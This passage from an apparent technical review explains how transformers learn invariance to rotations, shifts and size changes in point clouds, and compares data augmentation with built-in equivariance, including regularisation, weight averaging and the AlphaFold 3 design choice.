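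The kind of transformation mattered more than the number of transformed copies used in training. The networks needed few copies to learn to ignore shifts, rotations, reflections and uniform changes of size, all of which preserve angles. They needed many more for stretching and shearing, which change angles, and were still less accurate. On a standard collection of ten object categories, shifts and changes of size were the easiest to learn, and rotations took more copies. Combinations, such as a rotation with a shift, were harder than either transformation alone.

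The researchers then trained the networks on small transformations and tested them on larger ones. The learned invariance extended beyond the trained range, though to different degrees. The networks had little trouble with changes of size, but shifts, which had been among the easiest transformations within the range, became the hardest. For rotations and reflections, the transformer came close to PointNet, a network with modules that can learn to turn the input to a standard pose. For shifts, the transformer's answers changed less than PointNet's.

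Santos-Escriche and colleagues found a different mechanism for each transformation inside the trained networks. For rotation, the mechanism is in the attention scores, which a transformer computes for each pair of points by multiplying their coordinates through a learned matrix. If that matrix scales every coordinate equally, the score is proportional to the sum of the products of the points' coordinates. This sum depends only on the points' distances from the origin and the angle between them, which rotation about the origin does not change. For example, the points (2, 0) and (1, 3) give 2 × 1 + 0 × 3 = 2, and after a quarter turn to (0, 2) and (−3, 1) they still give 2. In networks trained on 16 rotated copies of each object, the attention weights hardly changed as an object turned.

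For shifts, every point put nearly all of its attention on one landmark point, and the network in effect subtracted that point's position from all the others. If the object moves 10 units to the right, so does the landmark, and the differences stay the same. This is canonicalisation, which the network learned on its own. It works only if the network picks the same landmark after the shift. It also needs the connection that carries each point's own numbers past the attention step, because without it there is nothing to subtract from. Networks without that connection could not be both accurate and invariant.

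Size invariance comes from layer normalisation, a standard component that subtracts the mean from each point's list of numbers and divides by their standard deviation. The lists (1, 2, 3) and (10, 20, 30) both become (−1.22, 0, 1.22). The connection that bypasses attention still carries the unnormalised numbers, but training reduced the influence of these numbers by making the output of attention much larger.

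The researchers identified these mechanisms by matching activity patterns to theory and by training cut-down networks containing only the relevant parts. They did not test whether disabling a mechanism in the full networks destroys the invariance, so the mechanisms probably cause the invariance there, but this is unproven.

### From points to pixels

Most of these mechanisms need coordinates as their input, which images do not supply. Rotating or shifting a point cloud changes its coordinates by simple arithmetic and loses no information. An image patch holds brightness values, and its location enters only through a position code. Subtracting a landmark patch would subtract its contents and a learned code, which do not in general behave like coordinates. Layer normalisation makes size easy to handle in point clouds because it cancels any multiplication of the input numbers. In an image, multiplying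 a patch's brightness values changes its contrast, not the size of what it shows, so layer normalisation gives an image network something closer to tolerance of contrast.

Point clouds and photographs differ even more for rotation in depth. A complete point cloud of a chair includes its far side, which a photograph doesn't show, so how easily a transformer learns three-dimensional rotations from point clouds doesn't show how easily it would learn them from photographs.

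Adly's task is even further from vision, since its only input is the position of one point in a ring. Still, both studies give reason not to treat transformations as interchangeable. How much augmentation a network needs depends on whether its operations suit the transformation, and for images this has to be measured separately. The image results so far are less encouraging than those on point clouds. Azulay and Weiss found that tolerance learned from shifted crops held mainly for typical photographs, and Chaman and Dokmanić found that it weakened when the photographs were upside down.

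### Between the two routes

Some methods keep an ordinary architecture but push it towards exact equivariance. Nordenfors and Flinth (2025), in *Data Augmentation and Regularization for Learning Group Equivariance*, start from a theorem about idealised training on every transformed copy. If the network's weights are equivariant at the start, they remain so. The balance can be unstable, however, so that a small disturbance grows. They therefore add a penalty to the training error:

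(γ/2) ‖A⊥‖²,

where A⊥ is the part of the weights that breaks equivariance. They prove that if γ is large enough, training draws the weights back to equivariance exponentially fast. In a small test with handwritten digits and quarter turns, a network with γ equal to 1 stayed close to equivariance if it trained on rotated copies and drifted away if it did not. With γ equal to 0.0001, even the network with rotated copies drifted. The method gives up one convenience of augmentation, because the designer has to work out in advance which weights are equivariant.

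Averaging can also make networks equivariant. In theory, the average of infinitely many networks, each trained on all the transformed copies from a different random start, is exactly equivariant. Training many networks takes a lot of computation, so Huang, Flinth and Gerken (2026), in *Boosting Data Augmentation with Stochastic Weight Averaging*, average the weights that a single network passes through late in its training. This made networks more equivariant under rotations in tests on five image datasets and seven kinds of network, and their theory predicts a gain beyond the general improvement that such averaging brings.

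### The dispute at large scale

AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, had rotation built into its architecture. Its successor, AlphaFold 3, is the best-known example of the learned approach. It dropped the constraint and trained on rotated copies of its training examples. This approach is practical because an ordinary transformer runs on well-optimised software, the designer need not choose the transformations before training, and the model can depart from the symmetry where the task is only roughly symmetrical. Huang and colleagues cite a report that removing built-in rotation made a model considerably easier to enlarge. They also cite a study in which sufficiently large networks with enough augmentation matched equivariant ones at classifying images on a sphere.

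Brehmer and colleagues reached a different result when they trained transformers to predict the motion of rigid bodies. Equivariant networks learned from fewer examples. Ordinary networks could learn from equally few if they trained for long enough on rotated copies, but the equivariant networks were more accurate at every amount of computation tested. More data, or more passes through it, can therefore replace a built-in symmetry, but this takes more computation.

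Building in rotational symmetry should help less with ordinary photographs, which have a top and a bottom, than with molecules and rigid bodies, which obey the symmetry exactly. The small gains of equivariant transformers on ImageNet fit this, and even on aerial photographs their advantage faded as the training data grew. The case for building in shift invariance is stronger, since very large training sets have not removed the errors that one-pixel shifts cause. However, it can require long training, as it did for the alias-free transformer.

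Designers have fewer options for rotation in depth, because neither a network's architecture nor altered copies of a photograph can supply views of an object's hidden side. The network has to get those views from other sources, such as rendered models, many photographs of the same object, or video, which shows views in sequence, as a chick sees them.
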